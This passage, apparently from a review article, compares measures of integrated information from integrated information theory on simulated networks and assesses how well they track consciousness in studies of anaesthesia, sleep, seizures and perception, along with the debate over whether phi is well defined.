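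The main part of the comparison uses eight units that follow the same kind of linear rule with Gaussian noise. Four of the six networks also appeared in Barrett and Seth's simulations: the one-way ring, the two-way ring and the two networks that their genetic algorithm found. The others are a two-way ring with two long-range shortcuts and a network in which every unit connects to every other. Mediano and colleagues scaled each network to a spectral radius of 0.9. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the connection matrix, and it must be below 1 for the activity to be stable.

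The original publications choose partitions in different ways, which could produce differences that have nothing to do with the measures. Mediano and colleagues therefore used one rule throughout and took the smallest value over all divisions into two groups of four, without dividing by K(P). With independent noise, the networks rank as follows, where 1 is the highest value:

| Network | Total information | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Stochastic interaction | ψ | Φ* | Φ_G | Causal density |
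|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best found, free strengths | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best found, fixed strengths | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-way ring with shortcuts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Every unit linked to every other | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The one-way ring's success is surprising, since it had only half the Φ of the two-way ring in Barrett and Seth's simulations. Scaling explains most of the difference between the results. Barrett and Seth gave every connection in both rings a strength of 0.25, whereas a spectral radius of 0.9 requires strengths of 0.9 in the one-way ring, 0.45 in the two-way ring and 0.13 in the fully connected network. The total information is then 6.64, 2.70 and 0.89 nats respectively, so the one-way ring has far more information to integrate.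 At a spectral radius of 0.5, the one-way ring's whole-minus-sum Φ would be 0.288 nats, just below the 0.297 of Barrett and Seth's best network.

Mediano and colleagues found the similar rankings encouraging for work with real data. But ψ and Φ_G rank the networks in the same order as total information, which is computed without a partition and does not measure integration. On these six networks, the measures may agree only because they all tend to grow with total information.

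The measures do not follow the complexity of the wiring either. Network scientists often measure this complexity with a small-world index, which is high when a network has both tight local clusters and short paths between distant units. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.4 between this index and each of ψ, Φ* and Φ_G, and conclude that more complex structures integrate less. But the correlations calculated from their printed rankings are −0.2 for ψ and Φ_G and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, none of these values is distinguishable from zero.

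### Noise, density and the verdict

Mediano and colleagues also varied the noise correlation in Barrett and Seth's best network and in random networks, averaging over 50 random networks for each combination of settings. Raising the noise correlation had these effects:

| Measure | Pair of units | Best eight-unit network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | falls below zero | stays positive | falls |
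| Stochastic interaction | rises | rises | rises |
| ψ | falls | rises slightly | falls |
| Φ* | falls | falls slightly | rises |
| Φ_G | no change | rises slightly | rises |
| Causal density | falls | falls slightly | falls |

In the random networks, every measure except Φ_G was highest at an intermediate density of connections. The scaling again explains part of this, because a denser network with the same spectral radius has weaker connections. When Mediano and colleagues plotted the measures against the average correlation between units, ψ, Φ*, Φ_G and causal density peaked at intermediate correlations. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with correlation, and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell.

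They consider such a peak necessary, but not sufficient, for a measure of dynamical complexity. They use this term to mean that the parts of a system behave differently from one another yet act together. They therefore recommend developing ψ, Φ* and causal density further. In their judgement, stochastic interaction mostly reflects correlated noise, Φ_G mostly reflects the strength of connections, and whole-minus-sum Φ is erratic.

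Causal density is the most consistent of the three measures, falling as noise becomes more correlated in all three settings. ψ and Φ* each change direction in one setting, so the two-unit system makes them look better behaved than they are. Φ_G also peaks at intermediate correlation. Its main fault in this comparison is that it responds to connections rather than to noise, as its designers intended.

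All these systems are linear and Gaussian, unlike neurons, and Mediano and colleagues call for further tests on discrete and non-Gaussian systems. They also judged the six measures by dynamical complexity rather than by agreement with IIT's phi, and they warn against treating any of them as an approximation to it.

### Tegmark's classification

Tegmark tried to choose among measures by their properties instead of their behaviour on examples. He described a measure of integration by four decisions:

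- how to approximate the system by two separate parts (five options)
- which probability distributions to compare (four)
- what to take as known about the system's state (three)
- how to measure the distance between distributions (seven)

This gives 420 combinations. Most are undefined, always zero or identical to another, and only 21 remain when the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Tegmark then narrowed these to nine by removing measures that can be positive for two unconnected parts, that vanish for every deterministic system, or that mainly reflect a poor choice of approximation.

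Six of the nine measures form pairs, with one measure calculated forward in time and the other backward. The smaller value in each pair is zero whenever influence runs in only one direction, as from the retina to the rest of the brain. IIT requires this because, under the theory, a conscious system must both affect itself and be affected by itself. Stochastic interaction and Φ* can be nonzero even when influence runs in only one direction.

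Tegmark's final list contains the three combined measures, the phi of IIT 3.0, stochastic interaction and a version of stochastic interaction for single states. One passage of his paper also lists Φ*, but another omits it. He excludes whole-minus-sum Φ because it can be negative, and ψ and Φ_G do not fit into his scheme.

Stochastic interaction is one of Tegmark's favourite measures, but Mediano and colleagues advise against it. The main objection is that it can exceed the total, and Tegmark does not require integrated information to stay below the total. His classification sets out the options, but the result depends on which properties one requires at the start.

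Tegmark also compared stochastic interaction with Φ* on 3,000 randomly generated distributions and found that their values were close. But in the pair of units with correlated noise, stochastic interaction is almost five times as large as Φ*. He accepts that the two can differ greatly where correlated noise dominates, and a test on random distributions provides little evidence about such cases.

### The cost and instability of partitions

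Eight units can be divided into two parts in 127 ways, 35 of which are even. Restricting the search to even divisions still leaves many to check in a large system, because most of its divisions are nearly even. Tegmark shows that the number of even divisions also grows exponentially. Twenty units have 92,378 even divisions, and 64 channels have about 9 × 10^17.

The restriction to even divisions can also exclude the division where the parts are least connected. If eight units form two unconnected groups of three and five, every even division splits a group, so the measures can be positive even though the system as a whole is not integrated.

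Allowing uneven partitions requires the correction K(P), which causes a different problem. Barrett and Seth encountered it in a two-way ring with shortcuts. The loss divided by K(P) was 0.0213 across the correct partition, which is even, and 0.0218 across an uneven one, so small estimation errors were enough to select the wrong partition. The losses before dividing by K(P), which give the value of Φ, were 0.127 and 0.097 respectively. Of ten simulated recordings with 3,000 time points, six gave a Φ near the correct value and four gave one near 0.097. More data did not help, since only four of ten recordings with 10,000 time points gave a Φ near the correct value.

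The same instability can occur without any estimation error. In the best network with fixed strengths, two partitions had corrected losses of 0.0421 and 0.0424. As Barrett and Seth gradually weakened one connection, the minimum moved from one partition to the other and Φ jumped. In their simulations, Φ_E was also twice the adapted Φ2008 for this network because the two measures had selected different partitions.

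Barrett and Seth considered two remedies and rejected both. Leaving out K(P) would bring back the bias toward splitting off single units. Reporting the corrected loss as Φ would make the result stable, but the result would no longer be an amount of information.

Faster searches have made larger systems manageable. Hidaka and Oizumi (2018), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, used Queyranne's algorithm to find the division that loses the least information without trying every division. The algorithm is certain to find it only if the loss is submodular, which means roughly that adding a unit to a group matters less the larger the group is. They proved that the mutual information between the parts meets this condition.

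Stochastic interaction and Φ_G are not submodular, so Queyranne's algorithm is not guaranteed to find their minimum information partition. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2018) tested the algorithm on both measures against exhaustive searches, using simulations and recordings from monkeys. The algorithm always found the right partition for stochastic interaction and almost always for Φ_G. Doubling the number of units multiplied the computing time by about 8 for stochastic interaction and 27 for Φ_G.

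Tegmark proposed a shortcut for linear systems that deletes the weakest connections until the largest connected group contains about half the units, then separates that group from the rest. He tested it on 7,000 random systems of 16 units. When the worst even division lost more than twice as much as the best, the shortcut found the best one 95 per cent of the time. When the divisions were more alike, it typically overestimated Φ by up to 15 per cent. None of these methods removes the jumps that Barrett and Seth found, because the jumps come from the rule for choosing a partition, not from the search.

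### Comparison with phi itself

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested several measures against the phi of IIT 3.0. The computation needed for phi grows more than fiftyfold with each added unit, so they used 2,032 small random networks, each with three to six on-off units. Each unit follows a deterministic rule, switching on if its excitatory inputs exceed its inhibitory ones by at least 1.

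Such a network soon settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. To obtain varied data, Nilsen and colleagues set each network to every possible state in turn and recorded what followed. The measures for recorded data therefore had an advantage that they lack with a spontaneously active brain. Since these measures give one value per network and phi gives one per state, the comparison uses the highest phi that each network reaches. The rank correlations with it were:

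| Measure | Correlation with highest phi |
|---|---|
| Φ2008, highest value | 0.838 |
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.827 |
| Φ* | 0.816 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity (how poorly the recording compresses) | 0.722 |
| Entropy of the recorded states | 0.711 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | 0.306 |

Φ* correlates with phi much more strongly than stochastic interaction does, but no more strongly than a count of reachable states, which does not measure integration. Part of the correlation may reflect network size, because average phi rose from 0.015 in networks of three units to 0.386 in networks of six, and larger networks can also reach more states.

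Many of the networks had a highest phi of exactly 0, because they were reducible, or exactly 1, usually because they contained a simple loop. Without these, the correlation fell to 0.703 for the number of reachable states, 0.698 for Φ* and 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. For most of the measures, a low value reliably indicated low phi, while networks with high values varied widely in phi. A cluster of networks also had high Φ* but low phi. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the better measures may be useful for comparing groups of networks but not for judging a single one.

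Agreement was also poor for individual states. Even Φ2008, the direct predecessor of the version of phi tested, had a correlation of only 0.622 with it. Shortcuts within the calculation of phi matched it much more closely. For example, considering only cuts that isolate a single unit gave a correlation above 0.99. But these shortcuts still need the probability of every transition, and they make the calculation feasible for only slightly larger networks.

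The study did not include whole-minus-sum Φ, ψ, Φ_G or causal density, so two of the three measures that Mediano and colleagues favour have not been tested against phi in a comparable way. Griffith's more recent comparison covers only his own synergy measures and successive versions of phi.

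## Whether any of the measures tracks consciousness

The claim that a measure tracks consciousness can mean that the measure falls when someone loses consciousness, that it does so more reliably than simpler statistics, or that it measures what IIT says consciousness is. Recordings can test the first two claims. The third depends mostly on whether phi has a definite value for a brain.

### Anaesthesia, sleep and seizures

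The broadest favourable evidence comes from Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*. They analysed functional MRI scans of 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice, taken while they were awake and under several anaesthetics. They computed Φ^R, the corrected version of whole-minus-sum Φ, for every pair of brain regions and averaged the results. The average fell under anaesthesia for every combination of species and drug except a mixture of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice. It rose again when the human volunteers recovered.

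Anaesthetics also affect breathing and blood flow, which could change an MRI signal by themselves. Luppi and colleagues therefore used an earlier experiment in which macaques received propofol continuously while an electrode stimulated the thalamus, deep in the brain. Stimulating the central thalamus roused the animals and raised Φ^R, and the higher voltage had the larger effect on both. Stimulating one animal's ventrolateral thalamus did not rouse the animal. Φ^R showed no clear change at the higher voltage but rose slightly at the lower one, so Φ^R and arousal do not match perfectly.

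An average over pairs of regions does not measure how integrated the whole brain is. If all connections between the hemispheres were severed, pairs within each hemisphere would still integrate information, so the average would stay above zero. Integrated information across the minimum information partition of the whole brain would be zero.

EEG results are less consistent. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, analysed 96 channels from 19 volunteers. Ten received ketamine, and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. The researchers could not search all the partitions of 96 channels, so they drew 600 random sets of eight channels, found the minimum information partition of each set and averaged the results. When the volunteers stopped responding, the average fell in the alpha band (8–13 Hz)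 but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands.

Deep isoflurane anaesthesia makes the EEG alternate between bursts of activity and near-silence. During the bursts, the average in the alpha band was about as high as in wakefulness. The average approached zero in every band only during the silences. Kim and colleagues concluded that their measure could not distinguish the states by itself. The formula they print is the one for stochastic interaction, so it includes correlations between channels at the same moment. Scalp electrodes pick up many such correlations because the current from one source in the brain reaches several electrodes. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about measures that exclude these correlations.

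Kim and colleagues counted people as anaesthetized when they no longer squeezed a hand on command, but an unresponsive person may be dreaming. *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* (Munn, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses EEG recordings that help with this problem. Researchers had sedated 20 volunteers with dexmedetomidine, called their names at intervals and asked whether they had just been experiencing anything. Φ* in the 20 seconds before a call was lower when the volunteers then reported no experience than when they reported a dream. It was highest when they were awake. Φ* also rose as two macaques with electrodes on the surface of the brain woke from natural sleep.

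This is the best evidence that one of the measures tracks experience rather than responsiveness. But the volunteers may have been less deeply sedated when they dreamed, in which case Φ* could be tracking arousal. Munn and colleagues also treated every channel as a separate part, so a brain made of several internally well-connected regions that did not interact could still have a high Φ*.

Epileptic seizures allow a test without anaesthetics. In *Consciousness transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory*, Baglivo, Campora and colleagues (2024) studied 26 seizures in six patients with electrodes deep in the brain. They computed Φ_AR, the form of whole-minus-sum Φ for non-Gaussian data, across the weakest division of six electrode contacts. Two epilepsy specialists rated the loss of consciousness in each seizure from 0 to 9. At contacts outside the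 region affected by epileptic activity, the size of the change in Φ_AR at the start of the seizure correlated with this rating at 0.78, compared with 0.46 inside that region.

The correlation is strong, but the analysis treats the 26 seizures as independent although they came from only six people. Its meaning is also uncertain. Baglivo and colleagues found that the contacts became more strongly correlated with one another during seizures and lost their division into distinct groups. IIT predicts a loss of consciousness when brain regions stop behaving differently from one another, but whole-minus-sum Φ tends to fall whenever channels become more redundant, whether or not the person loses consciousness.

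### Seeing a face and hearing a tone

IIT also makes predictions about people who stay awake, because it holds that the structure of integrated information determines what an experience is like. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues tested this in six surgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain (*Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, 2017). For each group of four channels, they calculated Φ* for all 11 subsets of two or more channels, each across its own minimum information partition. They then tested whether similar experiences go with similar patterns in these 11 values.

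In the main task, patients viewed a face with one eye and flashing coloured shapes with the other. The shapes often hid the face from awareness, so the same images could produce different experiences. In one patient, four channels over the right fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognizing faces, gave similar patterns for visible faces in three different tasks. The pattern changed when the patient did not see the face. Across all patients, the patterns from most groups of channels sorted the experiences no better than chance. The patterns that closely matched the experiences were more often patterns of Φ* than of mutual information or entropy.

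The survey of all electrode locations is better evidence for this comparison than the analysis of selected ones, because Haun and colleagues selected the channels in which Φ* rose most after a picture appeared. That selection could favor Φ* over the other two quantities.

A study of hearing gave a different result. In *Information-Theoretic Approaches in EEG Correlates of Auditory Perceptual Awareness under Informational Masking*, Veyrié, Noreña and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people to press a key when they detected a repeating tone among many distracting ones. They compared trials in which people heard the tone with trials in which they missed it. Neither Φ* nor Φ_G differed significantly overall (p = 0.48 and 0.86). The differences in stochastic interaction (p = 0.048) and multi-information (p = 0.043), which measures how strongly channels depend on one another at a single moment, were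 barely significant. A finer analysis by time window also found a very small difference in Φ*.

Unlike Φ* and Φ_G, stochastic interaction and multi-information are positive even when channels correlate only at the same moment. Hearing the tone therefore most likely changed how strongly the channels correlated, rather than how much the regions influenced one another. This change may not reflect awareness alone, because people pressed a key only when they heard the tone.

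### Do simpler statistics do as well?

In his 2019 doctoral thesis, *Integrated information theory in complex neural systems*, Martinez Mediano concluded that the available measures do not behave as IIT predicts when applied to neurophysiological data. He found the entropic brain hypothesis more useful. It links the richness of conscious experience to the entropy of brain activity and requires no partition. He still considered integrated information valuable for studying complex systems, whether or not they are conscious. He also presented integrated information decomposition, the source of Φ^R, as a way to repair some of the measures' faults. The later results with Φ^R therefore do not contradict his finding about the older measures.

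The study of dreaming provides the clearest case of a measure doing better than a simpler statistic. Munn and colleagues also calculated the complexity of each channel's signal, meaning how poorly it compresses, and averaged it across channels. This average was higher in wakefulness than in unconsciousness but, unlike Φ*, did not distinguish dreaming from unconsciousness. Φ* uses all the channels together, however, so a complexity measure that did the same would have been a fairer comparison.

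In the other studies, the competing measures were weaker or the comparison was uneven. In the thalamus experiment, Luppi and colleagues used four quantities to predict how aroused the macaques were: Φ^R, whole-minus-sum Φ, causal density and the net flow of information between regions. Together these explained 57 per cent of the variation in arousal, and Φ^R accounted for about half of that. This is good evidence that the correction to whole-minus-sum Φ matters. But the comparison included no measure of entropy or compressibility, so it did not test the entropic alternative.

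Baglivo and colleagues compared Φ_AR with signal power, whose change had a correlation of only 0.37 with the loss of consciousness. Comparing Φ_AR with the average correlation between contacts would have been a harder test, since that correlation rose during the seizures and directly affects whole-minus-sum Φ.

Veyrié and colleagues found that four of five entropy measures were higher when people heard the tone. This result is not directly comparable with those for Φ* and Φ_G, because the electrodes differed. Φ* and Φ_G were calculated only for electrodes over the temporal lobes, and even that took more than 3,400 hours of computing time. The entropy measures covered the whole scalp, and they increased over the front and centre of the head. Over the temporal lobes, none of the entropy measures differed significantly between heard and missed tones, and neither did Φ* or Φ_G.

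Results can also depend on how much of the past a measure includes. Darmon, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs*, compared ψ with Lempel–Ziv complexity in 12 people who sat with their eyes open or closed. They calculated ψ once with one past step and once with three to six, choosing the number for each recording by a standard statistical criterion. The table gives the difference between the conditions in standard deviations, which is positive where the measure was higher with eyes open.

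| Statistic | Full signal | Alpha rhythm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| ψ, one past step | −1.40 | −1.34 |
| ψ, three to six past steps | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Everyone was conscious in both conditions, so the experiment does not test whether ψ tracks consciousness. It does show that changing the number of past steps in the calculation can reverse the result. With one past step, the brain appears to integrate more information when the eyes are closed, and with several it appears to integrate less. Kim and colleagues, Munn and colleagues, and Baglivo and colleagues all used a single past step, so their results might also change with a longer past.

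### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful measure to come out of IIT is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which is calculated from the brain's response to a magnetic pulse rather than from spontaneous activity. Researchers send the pulse through the skull and record the response with EEG. The index is high if the response both spreads widely and differs from place to place, and low if it stays near the site of the pulse or looks much the same at every electrode.

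As Barrett and colleagues report, PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and clinicians use it to assess consciousness in patients with brain injuries. None of the measures for spontaneous recordings has a comparable clinical record.

PCI's success gives these measures little support, because PCI does not divide the brain into parts, compare a whole with its parts or measure how well the present state determines the past one. In one respect PCI is closer to phi than they are, because it is calculated from the brain's response to a disturbance. But phi requires the response to every possible state, and a pulse at one site tests only a few.

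PCI does not confirm IIT in particular, either. Barrett and colleagues think it supports the general idea that consciousness requires both information and integration, and they doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without some version of the theory. But they consider the results equally compatible with weaker versions of IIT. The results arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many specialized processes.

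### Proxies and approximations

Tononi's group at the University of Wisconsin would not accept a measure as phi merely because it falls under anaesthesia. They derive phi from six properties that they believe every experience has, which they call axioms:

- **Existence:** there is an experience.
- **Intrinsicality:** it exists for itself.
- **Information:** it is this specific experience and not another.
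- **Integration:** it is a unified whole.
- **Exclusion:** it has definite contents, no more and no less.
- **Composition:** it has a structure of parts and relations.

Integrated information theory turns each of its axioms into a requirement on the physical system. Its proponents treat all states as equally likely because of the intrinsicality axiom. The exclusion axiom requires comparing each candidate system with every system that overlaps it to find the one with the most integrated information. Longer recordings would not make Φ* or Φ^R meet these requirements. According to Barrett and colleagues, the measures applied to recordings reflect at most two of the six axioms.

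Barrett and colleagues also object to the word "approximation", which Tononi and his co-authors have used for measures applied to experimental data. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and one can put a limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how large the error could be. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two. Barrett and colleagues consider every measure so far applied to brain recordings a proxy for phi.

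The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that the phi of a grid of inactive logic gates grows without limit as one adds gates. The measures for recorded data are zero for a system that stays inactive, so phi can exceed these proxies by any amount.

The grid is also a problem for IIT, because it seems absurd that silent gates could be more conscious than a person. Barrett and colleagues reply that, under the theory, the grid would have only a minimal experience of empty, unchanging space. They conclude that phi alone does not capture how conscious a system is, and suggest also measuring how complex the structure of its experience is and how much that structure varies over time. If they are right, even a perfect measure of phi would describe only one aspect of the difference between wakefulness and anaesthesia.

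### Is there a phi to approximate?

Barrett and Mediano argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) that if phi is identical to the quantity of consciousness, no other formula should fit the axioms equally well, and phi should have a value for every physical system. They hold that phi meets neither condition. The first failure matters because the axioms are supposed to justify choosing phi over its rivals. If several formulas satisfy the axioms, that choice requires some further reason.

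Phi has no value for a system with memory, such as the brain in the usual models. Describing the brain in finer detail doesn't solve this problem, because IIT requires comparing every way of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, and using the one that gives the most integrated information. Even if the finest description has no memory, some coarser ones will, and phi has no value for those. For example, if a unit counts as "on" whenever any neuron in a group is firing, what it does next may depend on which neurons are firing, and its earlier states may provide clues about that.

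Barrett and colleagues discuss two possible repairs. One is to treat all past histories as equally likely, not just all past states, and to lengthen the history until the result settles. For some systems, such as a random walk, the result never settles. The other, which Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested in 2021, is to consider whole future trajectories instead of only the next state. But IIT also requires calculating how one part would develop if the present state of another part were unknown. If the system has memory, assigning probabilities to that present state is not enough to determine this.

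Barrett and colleagues suspect that phi may have to depend only on a system's spatial structure at one instant. This would remove the problem of memory but give up IIT's definition of integrated information in terms of past and future states. They also favour a version based on continuous fields, as in fundamental physics, which might lead to better proxies because brain recordings are continuous too.

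Some of the results that IIT's supporters cite do not require a value of phi. Andrew Haun and Tononi argued in 2019 that a grid of connected units has a cause–effect structure whose overlapping parts correspond to the overlapping regions of visual space. Later work related the feeling of passing time to chains of units connected in one direction. Barrett and colleagues count these accounts as achievements, since no other major theory of consciousness offers them. But the accounts rest on simple models of units without memory, so they do not show that phi is defined for a brain.

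### Strong and weak IIT

How much these objections matter depends on the version of IIT. In 2022 Mediano and several co-authors distinguished strong IIT from weak IIT. Strong IIT is Tononi's claim that consciousness in every physical system is identical to the quantities in the theory. Weak IIT is the search for measures of information and integration that help explain differences in consciousness in particular experiments. In this respect it resembles the dynamic core hypothesis, which Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998, before IIT.

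Strong IIT needs one formula that follows from the axioms and has a value for any system. None of the measures for recorded data is a candidate, so experiments with them cannot directly confirm or refute the theory. When stochastic interaction rises under anaesthesia in some frequency bands, a defender of strong IIT can answer that stochastic interaction is not phi. For the same reason, the defender cannot cite the fall of Φ^R as evidence that consciousness is identical to phi.

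Weak IIT does not need a unique formula. Φ* might be useful for one kind of recording and Φ^R for another, and the number of past steps to include is a modelling choice that researchers can test. But a measure that rises when people lose consciousness, or changes direction when someone alters the analysis, is a poor explanation of the difference between conscious and unconscious states. Each measure also has to be judged by the same standard as entropy and PCI, because weak IIT provides no axioms that would favour integrated information if a simpler statistic explained the results as well.
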